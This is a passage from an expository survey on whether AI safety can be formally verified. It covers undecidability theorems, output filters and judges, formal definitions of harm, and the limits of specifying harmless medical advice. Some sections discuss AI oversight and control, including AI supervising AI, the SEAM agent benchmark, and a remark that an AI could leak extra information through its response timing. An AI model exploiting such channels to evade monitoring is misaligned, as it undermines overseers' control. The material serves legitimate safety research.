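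The first of the paper's two theorems is that a sound and complete verifier cannot be fast. The proof relies on Katz and colleagues' NP-completeness result for ReLU networks, and on Rice's theorem for transformers idealised so that they can carry out any computation. Agarwal concedes that the part using Rice's theorem does not cover language models in actual use, which have limited input and precision.

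According to the second theorem, a sound and fast verifier cannot be complete, because a fast verifier can try only finitely many inputs, and an aligned and a misaligned system might agree on all of them. In Agarwal's example, a system with one parameter θ outputs 1 if its input is greater than θ and 0 otherwise. It counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. Systems with θ = 0.04 and θ = 0.06 differ only on inputs between those two numbers, so a verifier that tries no input there cannot tell them apart.

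However, a verifier that reads θ can tell them apart by comparing θ with 0.05. The theorem needs the assumption that the verifier only runs the system and never reads its parameters, but Agarwal's definition of a verifier contains no such restriction. With that assumption added, the argument fairly describes the limits of testing. It doesn't apply to tools like alpha-beta-CROWN, which work from the parameters.

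Agarwal also reports an experiment on a network with two inputs and 32 hidden ReLUs, trained to output at least 0.5 whenever both inputs lie between 0.5 and 1. Interval propagation proved the property for a box covering 49% of this square but failed on one covering 64%. Loose intervals are enough to explain the failure, which the paper presents as confirmation of the second theorem. Thirty-two ReLUs divide a plane into at most 529 regions, so a complete verifier could quickly settle whether the property holds.

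### Systems that rewrite themselves

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, asks whether a safety proof can still hold after a system changes itself. Safety is again any property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack. AGI here means a system that can carry out any computation and rewrite itself without restriction, though the term usually means AI that matches people across all kinds of tasks.

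In the paper's model, a fixed rule turns each program into its successor. The main theorem is that no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether its successor has the same safety status. The theorem applies if the rule makes at least one safe program unsafe and if a program that never produces output is unsafe and remains unsafe under the rule. As Gumbau Mezquita explains, this is Rice's theorem applied to the property of keeping the same status.

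The paper then concludes that only a system that has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate. This doesn't follow, as the paper's example shows. In that example, a program is safe if it gives an output for every input, and the rule replaces it with a program that gives no output for any input except 0. Every successor is unsafe, so anyone who knows the current program is safe also knows the next one won't be. Only the current program's safety is undecidable, and the conclusion assumes that this is already known.

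A system can also keep changing forever and remain provably safe. Suppose a program is safe if it always prints some text and never a digit, and suppose the rule adds an "a" to whatever a program prints, except that it changes "b" to "7". The rule satisfies the theorem's conditions because it makes the program that prints "b" unsafe. But a program that starts by printing "a" will then print "aa", "aaa", and so on, without ever printing a digit.

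The theorem assumes that self-modification is unrestricted. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that it may no longer apply if designers allow only a small set of changes, and that a single finite system can be checked exhaustively, but objects that no algorithm can verify a property across all possible finite machines. However, a developer needs a proof only for the machines in use.

Gumbau Mezquita also argues that using one AI to supervise another leads to an endless regress, because an adequate supervisor would have to be equally general and therefore equally hard to verify. Certificates avoid the regress because a small fixed program can check a proof that it could never have found. Gumbau Mezquita acknowledges this option but notes that the system must then forgo safe actions whose proofs are too complex.

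### Safe, trusted and general

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, prove that no AI system can be safe, trusted and an AGI at once, under their definitions of these terms. A system is safe if it never makes a false claim, although it may decline to answer. It is trusted if people assume it is safe. It is an AGI if it has at least some chance of solving each problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

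The proof adapts Turing's. Let A be a safe and trusted system that judges whether programs always stop. Let G be a program that runs A to check whether G always stops. If A outputs "yes", G runs forever, and otherwise G stops at once. A "yes" would therefore be false, and because A is safe, it never outputs a false claim, so G stops. Anyone who trusts A can use this reasoning to prove that G stops, but A cannot give the correct answer. Since people can solve a problem that A cannot, A is not an AGI.

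The result depends heavily on the word "every" in the definition of AGI, because one contrived question built from a system's own code is enough to disqualify that system. A similar problem can be built for a person. Suppose Alice never says anything false, and consider the sentence "Alice will never say that this sentence is true". Alice cannot say that it is true without being wrong, so she never will, and the sentence is true. Bob, who trusts Alice, can work this out and say so. Few people would conclude that Alice is less intelligent than Bob. Panigrahy and Sharan accept that a system with this limitation could still solve a vast number of interesting problems, and they do not claim that human reasoning is superior.

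This definition of safety has little to do with harm. For the 2026 conference version, *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, Panigrahy and Sharan changed "safe" to "accurate" and "AGI" to "human-level reasoning". They also added a theorem about A's ability to recognise programs that enter harmful states. It assumes that A itself never enters such a state, so it cannot show that harmless AI is impossible.

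Panigrahy and Sharan also prove a version that doesn't require unlimited computation. For any number of steps T, there is a program that people who trust A can easily prove will not stop within T steps. If A itself runs for slightly less than T steps, it must answer "don't know" about this program. This result could apply to a real AI system that checks programs, provided that the system never makes a false claim. Current language models make false claims, so they don't meet this condition.

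### What applies to a present language model

A language model reads at most a fixed number of tokens, called its context window, and calculates with numbers of a fixed length. In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) point out that a network whose input has L bits has only 2^L possible inputs. The question is therefore decidable, because a program could in principle run the network on each input and have a judge label the outputs. But running every input is impractical for a language model. Melo and colleagues suggest designing systems so that such checks take around 2^80 steps, and a language model has more than 2^80 possible prompts that are just five tokens long.

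The most relevant theorems come from Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024), in *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, because they concern transformers specifically. The paper studies encoders, which read a text and return a single number, and asks whether any text makes a given encoder return 1. If 1 stands for a violation, this is the verifier's search for a counterexample. The answer depends on what the encoder is allowed to do:

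- With exact arithmetic and texts of any length, the problem is undecidable.
- With a limit on the length of the text, it is decidable. It is NP-complete if the size of the problem is taken to grow in proportion to the limit.
- With numbers of a fixed length and texts of any length, it is decidable but at least as hard as any problem in a class called NEXPTIME. The hardest problems in this class provably have no fast general solution, whereas for NP-complete problems this is only a widely held belief.

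Current language models have a length limit and use fixed-length numbers, so the undecidability result doesn't apply to them. The other results apply to transformers as a class. They imply that a sound and complete method will be slow on some transformers, at least if P ≠ NP, as is widely believed, but they don't identify which ones. They also don't set a minimum amount of work for any one model, since its structure could allow a short proof. Sälzer and colleagues also note that their undecidability theorem does not rule out incomplete methods. The theorems therefore don't explain why verifiers currently fail on large language models. The more immediate reasons are practical, such as bounds that loosen with every layer.

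*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) uses Agarwal's theorems and several similar ones to argue that general guarantees of alignment are unattainable. Großmann acknowledges that these are worst-case results and that some restricted systems may be easy to verify. These theorems are a good reason not to expect one procedure that can certify every AI system, but a weaker reason to give up on proofs about a particular system.

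An agent is a program that runs a language model repeatedly and carries out the actions the model chooses. Melo and colleagues observe that this loop may never stop, even though each run of the model does. If the agent can also save notes to files and read them later, the context window no longer limits what it can compute. Ending the loop after a fixed number of steps makes the system's properties decidable again, but it doesn't make the system safe.

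Rice's theorem also limits what an agent can check. Suppose a programming agent has to decide whether code from the internet is safe to run. No agent can correctly sort all programs into safe and unsafe ones. The agent could refuse to run any program it cannot prove safe, but it would then reject some harmless programs.

### Designing for proof

Melo and colleagues argue that the impossibility theorems concern arbitrary programs, which engineers don't have to build. Engineers can start with components that provably have some property and combine them only in ways that preserve it. For example, each layer of an ordinary neural network finishes its calculation in a fixed number of steps, so any finite stack of layers does too. This method can produce an unlimited number of systems with a proved property, even though no checker could recognise every system that has it.

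*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) takes the same approach much further. Tegmark and Omohundro want powerful AI to run only as code that comes with a machine-checkable proof of safety, on hardware that will not run anything else. They also argue that if a safety property of a finite computer has no proof, there must be a way to violate it. This is correct in principle, because an exhaustive check of a finite machine is a proof. But the shortest proof may be too long for anyone to write down, so failing to find one is not strong evidence of a flaw.

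Design helps much less with a network that gets its abilities from training. Tegmark and Omohundro largely accept this. They expect that their provable systems "will generally not be neural networks", because the inner workings of language models look far too messy to verify. They would use neural networks to discover algorithms and then turn those algorithms into ordinary code. An AI could write the code directly, or interpretability tools could extract it from the trained network. They expect little or no loss of performance, because they think neural networks have an advantage only during learning.

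There is little evidence that this would work for a language model. Researchers have understood complete networks well enough to prove useful bounds only for toy models. Nobody knows whether a program simple enough to verify could match a language model's knowledge of medicine, for instance. Much of that knowledge may consist of many small facts and exceptions, with no compact algorithm behind them.

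A network's design can still guarantee some properties that hold whatever values training gives the parameters. Melo and colleagues give the example of an image classifier whose output should be a probability. If the last step forces every number into the range from 0 to 1, training cannot change that. The Lipschitz networks described earlier use the same principle to limit how fast the output can change. But whether a language model gives harmless advice depends on its parameters, because the same design with different parameters could recommend almost anything. Building the model from safe components doesn't help either, because a single layer gives no advice, so it is neither harmful nor harmless by itself.

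Melo and colleagues' more general solution is to leave the network as it is and add a filter. A judge examines each output, and if it rejects one, the system returns a fixed reply that the judge is known to accept. As long as the network and the judge always stop, the judge provably accepts every output the system returns, however the network behaves. They say the main practical difficulty is defining the judge.

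## Formal definitions of harm

A judge that rejects every harmful output needs an exact definition of harm. The definition philosophers discuss most is the counterfactual comparative account, under which an act harms someone if it leaves them worse off than they would have been without it. Whether they are worse off than before the act does not matter. A doctor who slows a fatal disease does not harm the patient, even if the patient gets sicker during treatment, because the patient would have been even sicker without the doctor.

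### Cases the comparative account gets wrong

The account gives implausible results when a second cause would have done the same damage anyway. In an example from the philosopher Ben Bradley, Batman dies of a heart attack, and a millisecond later a flaming cannonball hits his body. The cannonball would have killed him if he had still been alive, so the account implies that the heart attack did him no harm. It also implies that a thief does no harm if another thief would have stolen the same things soon afterwards. Philosophers call this problem preemption.

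The account also counts too many things as harm. In Bradley's example, Batman buys golf clubs for Robin and then decides to keep them. Robin would have been happier with the clubs, so the account implies that Batman has harmed him. Bradley finds this implausible because Batman has merely failed to benefit Robin (quoted in Hanna 2016, *Harm: Omission, Preemption, Freedom*).

One possible repair is to count only actions as harm, never failures to act, but that would excuse a doctor who ignores a patient in their care. Tahzib, in *What is the explanatory role of the harm principle*, quotes the philosopher Joseph Raz, who argued that people also do harm when they neglect a duty and so leave someone worse off than that person should be. On this view, the doctor harms the patient, but Batman does not harm Robin by failing to give him golf clubs, because Robin has no right to them. Identifying harm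 then requires first deciding what people owe each other.

Another difficulty is that "without the act" can mean several things. In *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) discuss a case in which the Joker sprays tear gas in one of Batman's eyes. The Joker would otherwise have sprayed both eyes, but he could also have walked away. Batman is better off than if the Joker had sprayed both eyes, but worse off than if the Joker had walked away. Whether the Joker harmed Batman therefore depends on which alternative is used for comparison, called the baseline.

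In *Doing Away with Harm* (2012), Bradley argued that harm is a "Frankensteinian jumble" and that philosophers should replace the concept with better-behaved notions instead of trying to repair it. Rabenberg's *Harm* (2015) reports that Bradley set seven requirements for a theory of harm, including that it fit people's judgements about particular cases. Bradley thought the comparative account was the most plausible one available, but that preemption and failing to benefit were fatal to it, and no rival had won much support.

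An obvious replacement is to consider only how well off people end up. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) argue in *Counterfactual harm* that this would leave out something doctors care about. In reply to Bradley, they and Beckers and colleagues both point out that his problem cases closely match old puzzles about what it means for one event to cause another, and that causation researchers already have mathematical tools for those puzzles.

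### Two treatments with the same recovery rate

Half the patients with a certain disease die without treatment. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the other 40%, half of whom recover anyway, so 80% recover in total. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. The recovery rates are equal, but Richens and colleagues say that doctors systematically prefer treatment 1, because treatment 2 kills some patients who would have recovered without it.

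To express this difference, Richens and colleagues use a causal model, which is a set of variables with equations that determine each one from its causes. Anyone with the model can change an action, keep everything else about the patient the same, and calculate what would have happened. In this model, three hidden traits decide each patient's fate. Half the patients are robust, meaning that they recover without treatment. Separately, 40% are resistant to treatment 1 and 20% are allergic to treatment 2. The traits are independent of one another. A patient on treatment 1 recovers if they are robust or not resistant, and a patient on treatment 2 recovers if they are not allergic. For every 100 patients, the model gives these numbers:

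| Without treatment | With treatment | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovers | Recovers | 50 | 40 |
| Dies | Recovers | 30 | 40 |
| Recovers | Dies | 0 | 10 |
| Dies | Dies | 20 | 10 |

Richens and colleagues define expected harm as the average, over all patients, of

max(0, U(outcome under the baseline action) − U(actual outcome)),

where U is the utility, a number that measures how good an outcome is for the person. The maximum with zero stops one patient's gain from cancelling another's loss. If recovery counts as 1, death as 0 and the baseline is no treatment, then expected harm is the probability that a patient dies with treatment but would have recovered without it. That is 0 for treatment 1 and 0.1 for treatment 2.

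Expected benefit is the same average with the two utilities swapped, and it is 0.3 for treatment 1 and 0.4 for treatment 2. Benefit minus harm always equals the improvement in average utility over the baseline, which is 0.3 for both treatments. A system that maximises average utility therefore ranks them equally. Richens and colleagues propose subtracting λ times the harm from the utility, where λ expresses how strongly the user wants to avoid harm. With λ = 1, treatment 1 scores 0.8 and treatment 2 scores 0.7.

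Avoiding harm in this sense differs from avoiding risk. In another example, an AI assistant manages an investment with an expected return of $100 and large random swings. One option adds a certain $10 to the return. An assistant that penalises variability never picks this option. If the penalty is high enough, it cancels the investment, because it treats market losses as if it had caused them. An assistant that penalises harm never cancels the investment. If λ, the weight on harm, is below about 12, it multiplies the stake by 20, which raises the expected return to $2,000 with an expected harm of about $158.

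Richens and colleagues handle the golf clubs example by choosing a suitable baseline. Nobody expects Batman to give the clubs away, so the baseline is that he keeps them, and keeping them does no harm. If Robin had already paid for the clubs in a shop, the baseline would be that the shop hands them over, so the shop would harm him by keeping them.

Richens and colleagues handle preemption by letting the user exclude some of an action's effects from the comparison. Suppose Alice robs Bob moments before Eve would have done so. If the user excludes the theft's effect on Eve, Bob would otherwise have kept his money, so Alice harmed him. But two cases with identical equations can need different treatment. In one, Alice steals a dollar from Bob, which prevents Eve from stealing two. In the other, Alice shoots Bob dead to spare him from being tortured to death by Eve. Most people would say that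 Alice harmed Bob in the first case, but many would deny it in the second. To match both judgments, Richens and colleagues exclude the effect on Eve in the theft and include it in the shooting. They base this choice on what people mean by harm in each case, not on the formula.

### What a perfect trial cannot measure

In a trial, each patient either receives a treatment or does not, so nobody can observe what would have happened to that patient otherwise. A perfect trial of unlimited size would show that 50% of untreated patients recover and that 80% recover with either treatment, but it would not show how many of those who died on treatment 2 would have recovered without it.

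Treatment 2 harms nobody if every allergic patient would have died anyway, and it harms 20% of patients if every allergic patient is robust. The figure of 10% depends on the assumption that being allergic and being robust are independent. The trial results for treatment 1 are identical, so they also allow any harm between 0 and 20%. The figure of zero for treatment 1 depends on a claim about how the drug works, namely that it does nothing when it fails to cure.

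In general, the trial shows that harm is at most the recovery rate without treatment or the death rate with it, whichever is smaller. Richens and colleagues suggest using such an upper limit when the causal model is unknown. This is cautious, but here the limit is 20% for both treatments, so it removes the difference the definition was meant to capture.

Further knowledge can narrow the range. If a blood test could identify robust patients beforehand, researchers could count the deaths among them directly in a trial. Otherwise they have to fill the gap with assumptions. Richens and colleagues also applied their method to published trial data on the antipsychotic aripiprazole, and found that a somewhat lower dose could cut expected harm by 90% while losing only 2% of the average improvement. Their model assumes that part of the random variation in a patient's result would be the same at every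 dose, so it cancels out when doses are compared. No trial could confirm this, because researchers would have to give the same patient two different doses at the same time.

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) reach a similar conclusion about AI systems in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*. An observer who sees a system's decisions and their results can narrow down how much harm the system expects to cause, but generally cannot determine the exact amount.

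Medical statisticians disagree about whether such probabilities should affect treatment. Philip Dawid and Stephen Senn defend the usual rule of treating whenever treatment raises the average recovery rate. Scott Mueller and Judea Pearl want to give harm more weight than benefit. For a doctor who counts harm three times as heavily as benefit, Treatment 2 is worth giving only if it harms fewer than 15% of patients, and the trial cannot show whether it does.

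### Agents that ignore what would have happened otherwise

In *Counterfactual harm*, Richens and colleagues call an objective factual if it scores an action only by the circumstances, the action and its outcome. Standard machine learning uses factual objectives, including scores learned from human feedback. The paper's main theorem is that, for any factual objective, conditions can change in a way that makes the objective favour needless harm. Harm is needless if another available action is at least as good for the user on average and causes less expected harm.

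For example, suppose a doctor can choose between treatment 2 and treatment 3, which also has an 80% recovery rate and harms 10% of patients. In one population, every patient who is allergic to treatment 2 would have died anyway, so treatment 2 harms nobody and is the better choice. In another, all the allergic patients would have survived without treatment, so treatment 2 harms 20% and treatment 3 is better. The recovery rates are the same in both populations, so a factual objective ranks the treatments the same way in both, and any such ranking permits needless harm in at least one of them. Retraining the system in the new population does not help if the objective stays the same.

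The theorem requires a baseline and at least two other actions. Each action's best result must be better than every other action's worst result, so that the choice depends on what the actions lead to. The changed conditions may alter only how outcomes arise. These assumptions are mild, but the theorem does not establish how likely a harmful change is or how much harm it would cause.

Richens and colleagues also prove that an objective that subtracts λ times the harm never favours needless harm, in any conditions. But the proof assumes that the system has the correct causal model for the new conditions. A system that had only the recovery rates could not tell the two populations apart either, whatever its objective, because the rates do not show who would have recovered without treatment.

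### A default level of well-being

Beckers and colleagues use a default utility instead of a default action. This is a level of well-being that serves as the standard for the situation. An action harms a person if it meets two conditions:

- the outcome is worse for the person than the default;
- for some alternative action, choosing the actual one instead caused this outcome rather than a better one.

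The definition of "caused" comes from Halpern's earlier work. To test whether an action caused an outcome, an analyst changes the action in the model and may hold some other facts as they actually were. One such fact in Batman's case is that the cannonball did not kill him, since he was already dead. If the analyst holds that fact fixed and removes the heart attack, Batman lives, so the heart attack caused his death. If the default is that he is alive, the heart attack also harmed him.

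The golf clubs example does not meet the first condition, because Robin is no worse off than in the default, where he has no clubs. The same reasoning applies to a customer who leaves no tip. The customer harms the waiter in the United States, where waiters rely on tips and the default includes one, but not in a country where nobody expects a tip. The equations and utilities can be identical in the two countries, so only the default determines whether the customer does harm.

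Beckers and colleagues also consider a self-driving car that detects a stationary car ahead. The driver, Bob, would need ten seconds to take over, but the crash is eight seconds away. The car steers into the safety fence, which injures Bob less severely than the crash would have. The utilities are 1 for no injury, 0.5 for the fence and 0 for the crash. If the only options are to hit the fence or do nothing, the car harmed Bob, but not "strictly", because doing nothing would have been worse. Bob says that with a warning he could have swerved around the stationary car. If the model includes that option and Bob is right about his driving, the car strictly harmed him. The definition shows that the dispute is about which options belong in the model, but does not settle it.

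Each group has found cases that the other's definition handles badly. Beckers and colleagues object that, under Richens and colleagues' definition, a default action can never cause harm. If following the guidelines is the default, a doctor who follows them and triggers a rare allergic reaction would have harmed nobody. Richens and colleagues reply that the default is only a point of comparison, and that to learn what the drug did, one should compare it with no drug.

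Beckers and colleagues give a counterexample to their own definition of harm. An officer sees a soldier drowning in a river covered by two enemy snipers. If the officer attempts a rescue, the first sniper will shoot the soldier, and if he does not, the second will. The officer stays on the bank, and the second sniper kills the soldier. If we hold fixed the fact that the first sniper never fired, a rescue would have saved the soldier. Under their definition, the officer therefore harmed the soldier, even though the soldier would have died whatever the officer did.

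Richens and colleagues can avoid this verdict by choosing which effects to count. Beckers and colleagues object that this freedom lets users tailor the result, and want a principled way to choose. This matters for verification because a specification has to fix the rule before anyone knows which cases will come up. The rule Beckers and colleagues propose leaves only the model and the default to be chosen, but it sometimes gives verdicts that few people would accept. It can also be slow to apply, since deciding whether an action did harm is NP-hard, though they expect most models to be small enough for this not to matter.

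### How much harm, and to how many people

*Quantifying Harm* (2022), which Beckers, Chockler and Halpern have since expanded, defines the amount of harm as how far the actual outcome falls below either the default or the better outcome under an alternative, whichever is lower. If several alternatives qualify, the largest gap counts. For example, if the default is the customary $20 tip but a diner has only $5 in cash, leaving $1 harms the waiter by $4, because $5 was the most the waiter could have received.

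Beckers and colleagues apply this definition to the two treatments, with recovery as the default. Treatment 2 harms 20% of patients, because it causes every death that follows it, including those of patients the disease would have killed anyway. Treatment 1 harms 16%, because four in five of the 20% who die after it would have survived on treatment 2. The same method gives 46% for withholding treatment, because at least one of the treatments would have saved 92% of the patients who die without any.

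| Choice | Harmed, with no treatment as the baseline | Harmed, with recovery as the default |
|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 0% | 46% |
| Treatment 1 | 0% | 16% |
| Treatment 2 | 10% | 20% |

Beckers and colleagues argue that the measure in the middle column favours neglect, because a doctor who treats nobody harms nobody. Richens and colleagues object to the kind of comparison used in the right-hand column. Treatment 1 never lowers anyone's chances compared with no treatment, and doctors would normally call it less effective for some patients, not harmful to them. If treatment 2 did not exist, the 16% would fall to zero, so under this comparison, inventing a riskier drug makes the safer one count as harmful.

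The choice of default can also reverse a decision. A patient can continue with a medicine that keeps them stable, with a utility of 0.5, or have an operation that cures them completely nine times out of ten and otherwise kills them. If the default is full health, the medicine causes a harm of 0.5 and the operation an expected harm of 0.1. If the default is the patient's present condition, the medicine causes no harm and the operation an expected harm of 0.05.

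Adding up harm across people also requires choosing a default. In one example, five patients will die without new organs, and a hospital could save them by killing Billy, a healthy passer-by. Beckers and colleagues make everyone's present condition the default, so killing Billy harms him and sparing him harms nobody. But in the example of the two treatments, they made recovery the default for people who were already ill. If they did the same here, sparing Billy would harm the five patients. They have reasons for each choice, but they also relied on the intuitive verdict to choose the default that produces it.

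A plain sum also doesn't account for who suffers the harm. If a policy harms 1,000 people out of 100,000, most people would object more strongly if the victims all came from one poor minority than if they were a random sample of the population. Beckers and colleagues therefore add a penalty when the average harm to a listed group exceeds the average for everyone by more than a set threshold. Somebody has to choose the groups, the threshold and the penalty.

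Beckers and colleagues also let people overweight or underweight small probabilities. In one example, driving at the speed limit carries a one-in-a-million risk of death per trip, and driving at 80% of the limit halves it. Minimising expected harm favours the slower speed, but most drivers prefer the faster one. Beckers and colleagues can reproduce that preference by treating the risk as zero. For a risk that feels new and frightening, such as a poisonous gas, they would give the same probability extra weight.

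This is a questionable basis for a safety specification, though it may describe how people react. If five million people each take a one-in-a-million risk of death, five will die on average, and giving each risk a weight of zero leaves those deaths out of the total. Beckers and colleagues accept that policymakers will have to decide how far to follow people's reactions.

### What has to be supplied from outside

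All these definitions take three things as given: a causal model, a scale of how good outcomes are, and a baseline or default. Richens and colleagues leave the baseline to the user, just as researchers running a medical trial must choose which treatment to compare a drug with. Beckers and colleagues offer no general recipe for choosing the default and see this flexibility as an advantage. If people disagree about whether a doctor harms a patient in great pain by ending the patient's life, the definition can represent this as a disagreement about the default.

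The choice of utility scale raises similar questions. Beckers and colleagues usually use the affected person's utilities, but suggest that a parent's view may count when judging whether a child is harmed by not getting ice cream. In the treatment example, every recovery has the same value. If treatment 1 left some survivors disabled, someone would have to decide how bad disability is compared with death.

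A proof based on such a definition could show, for example, that expected harm stays below 0.001 for a given model, scale and baseline. Even if the proof is correct, the same system could exceed that limit with a different baseline. For the patient on a blood thinner, the baseline might be no answer, the advice a dentist would have given, or the best advice available.

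## Why harm from advice is so hard to specify

To prove that the adviser's answer to the patient on a blood thinner is harmless, a developer could start with a rule that a simple program can check, then strengthen it step by step. Each step brings the rule closer to what people mean by "harmless" but makes it harder to check.

### Five specifications for one answer

A very simple rule is that no answer may recommend a dose above a listed maximum. A program can check this without modeling the patient, by finding the drug names and quantities in the text and comparing them with a table. To interpret "two tablets", the program also needs the strength of each tablet. The rule misses the main danger here, which is advice to stop the drug for a fortnight, because a dose of zero is below the maximum. A crude program would also reject a useful warning that ten tablets in one day could be fatal.

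Requiring answers not to contradict a named guideline covers more. Suppose the guideline tells patients to keep taking the drug before a simple extraction if a recent blood test was satisfactory. Someone has to write the guideline in a formal language. To look for contradictions, a program then has to translate the answer into the same language, and it also needs the patient's test result. Translation is the weak point, because a sentence like "you may not need your tablets" has several meanings. *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* (Young, 2025) reports a proof that deciding whether a set of ambiguous terms has a consistent reading is NP-complete. The proof turns each variable of a 3-SAT puzzle into a term with two meanings. As with neural networks, this result concerns the worst case. An answer with ten such terms has only 1,024 readings, and a program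 can try them all once someone has listed the meanings.

An answer can follow the guideline and still do harm. It might correctly advise the patient to stay on the drug, then recommend ibuprofen for the pain. Ibuprofen makes bleeding more likely in people who take blood thinners, but a guideline on extractions may not mention painkillers. The rule also rejects some good answers. If a surgeon who knows the patient's history has said to stop the drug, "do what your surgeon told you" contradicts the guideline.

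The developer could look at results instead and require that no patient die within 30 days of the answer. Deaths are easy to count afterwards, but a proof has to be made before the answer is given, so someone must model what patients will do after reading it and how their bodies will respond. No adviser can satisfy this rule, because some patients will die whatever they read. If 3% of patients of a certain age die each year, about one in 400 will die in any 30 days. The developer would have to limit the increase in deaths over some baseline. Even then, the rule would allow an answer that leads to a disabling stroke or to a death on day 31. An adviser trained to keep the count low might learn to recommend putting off the extraction for a month, so that any deaths it causes fall outside the 30 days.

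A broader rule is that the answer must leave the patient no worse off. It covers strokes and pain as well as death but, like the formal definitions of harm, needs a causal model, a scale of outcomes and a baseline.

The rule is also hard to satisfy when every option is risky. Suppose that staying on the drug causes serious bleeding in one patient in 100, and stopping it causes a stroke in one in 200. A limit of one in 1,000 on serious harm would forbid both pieces of advice. It would also forbid silence, because a patient who gets no answer still has to do one or the other. The developer could instead compare the outcome with what would have happened without an answer. But then the adviser could approve a patient's plan to stop the drug and still pass, because a patient who was going to stop anyway is no worse off.

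Patients also disagree about which outcome is worse. A Jehovah's Witness who refuses blood transfusions has more to fear from bleeding, while a pianist may fear a stroke more. The most demanding rule therefore requires that the advice leave the patient no worse off by their own considered values, and leave nobody else worse off. The values must be considered ones because a patient who has just watched a friend have a stroke may choose differently after a week's thought. The people protected by the rule include the relative who would have to care for the patient.

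Even with complete information about everyone, it is unclear how to combine their interests. In *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, Eckersley discusses theorems from ethics that appear to show that no formal definition of a good outcome for a population can respect all of people's strong moral intuitions. The most demanding rule is close to what people mean by "harmless", so few harmful answers would satisfy it. But no program can check whether an answer satisfies it, because nobody can supply the patient's considered values or a list of everyone the answer will affect.

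### Why advice is harder than steering

The proofs about the aircraft networks also did not cover the consequences of the networks' outputs, but many of those can be calculated from physics, because an aircraft that turns at a given rate follows a predictable path. An adviser's words, by contrast, have no effect until somebody reads them, forms a belief and makes a choice.

This is why true statements can do harm. "People on this drug bleed more after an extraction" is true, but a patient who reads only that may stop taking the drug, because the sentence doesn't mention that stopping risks a clot. Checking each statement for accuracy would not reveal the problem. An omission can do harm even if the patient never asked about the missing information. If the patient asks how many days before the extraction to stop, an adviser that gives only a number fails to warn them that stopping may be dangerous.

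Harm can also come from a combination of harmless pieces. *SEAM* (2026) tests AI agents that operate a computer on tasks designed around this problem. If I is the user's instruction and o₁ to oₙ are the pages the agent sees, each task satisfies

harm(I) = false, harm(oᵢ) = false for every i, and harm(I, o₁, …, oₙ) = true.

One page gives a fact about a person, another gives a fact about an object, and a third connects the two. Similarly, the patient might mention the blood thinner in one conversation and ask about painkillers for a toothache in another. A judge that sees only the second conversation has no reason to reject ibuprofen.

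*SEAM* counts an action as harmful if a careful human reader would judge that it harms the person it is for, rather than defining harm by a formula. Two annotators applied this standard to 36 of the tasks without knowing which versions were harmful, and agreed almost completely. Neither would carry out any of the harmful versions as asked, and between them they would complete 71 of the 72 harmless ones. People can often recognise harm reliably in particular cases without being able to define it.

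Harm is even harder to specify when advice has many possible uses. The aircraft system chooses from five pieces of advice for one aircraft. A text adviser can write almost anything, and its readers might include a patient, a carer, a novelist or someone who wants to poison a relative. The same paragraph on dangerous doses could help the first three readers but also help the fourth carry out the poisoning.

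### A sound model of the reader

When verifiers cannot predict behaviour exactly, they use over-approximations. The proposal for "guaranteed safe AI" would check an AI system's outputs against a mathematical model of the world. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, by Nora Ammann, a co-author of the proposal, argues that such a model can be useful without being precise. For example, it might state only that a temperature stays below 50 degrees, which could be enough to prove that a machine will not overheat.

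Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied by asking how anyone would produce a sound over-approximation of human psychology, or write a specification that prevents an AI from exploiting it.

Assuming that a reader may do anything at all is certainly a sound over-approximation, but it makes every answer unsafe, because the patient might stop taking the drug after reading any text. A narrower model, in which patients either follow the advice or ignore it, would make some proofs possible. But it is false, because some patients read only half a sentence and others follow the advice for two days before a relative changes their minds. Nobody has found a model that is narrow enough to be useful and known to include every reader. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who attended the workshop where researchers drafted the proposal, called the idea that useful sound over-approximations are feasible "risible".

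Another commenter tried to meet Shah's challenge by limiting how much information reaches people. The commenter assumed that nobody can manipulate a person with fewer than N bits, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. Then, if each use of the AI conveys at most one bit, people are safe as long as they use it fewer than N times. The commenter admitted that nobody knows a good value for N, and that an AI could leak extra information through the time it takes to answer.

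This limit is far too strict for ordinary advice, since a 200-token answer from a vocabulary of 100,000 can carry about 3,300 bits. It is also too weak to prevent harm, since answering "yes" to "should I stop taking my tablets?" takes a single bit and could cause a stroke. Ammann's version adds a proof that the output is the only correct solution, so the AI can only give that solution or decline. This makes sense for a well-defined engineering problem, but for the patient's question it would require a specification that already picks out the one right answer.

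Ammann proposes the approach for uses such as power grids and supply chains, not for chatbots. She thinks language is too open a domain for a formal specification of safety, and that the approach is poorly suited to problems that depend on what individual people do.

### The cost of leaving something out

Many researchers think that no written specification will capture everything people value. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky developed both parts of the argument for this view. The first is that human values are complex, meaning that no short description covers them. *Complexity of value*, an article in the online encyclopedia Arbital, uses the philosopher William Frankena's list of things worth having for their own sake, such as health, knowledge, beauty and friendship. The article argues that nobody could write the list as one page of computer code, because many items need long definitions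 of their own. It concedes that this is an intuition and that a proof would have to settle deep questions about what values are.

The second part is that values are fragile: a description of them with one thing missing can lead to a future with almost no value. LessWrong Wiki's *Complexity of value* compares this to dialling nine of a phone number's ten digits correctly, which does not reach somebody 90% similar to your friend. In *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky imagines a powerful mind that has every human value except the dislike of boredom, so it finds the best possible experience and repeats it forever. He thinks that more than one omission would be this bad, though not every one. He concludes that a good future requires AI systems to inherit human values in detail.

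Complex values are fragile only when something pushes hard towards whatever their description rewards and sacrifices everything else to get it. Without that pressure, omitting a detail may do little harm, just as soup made from a long recipe is usually fine without the parsley.

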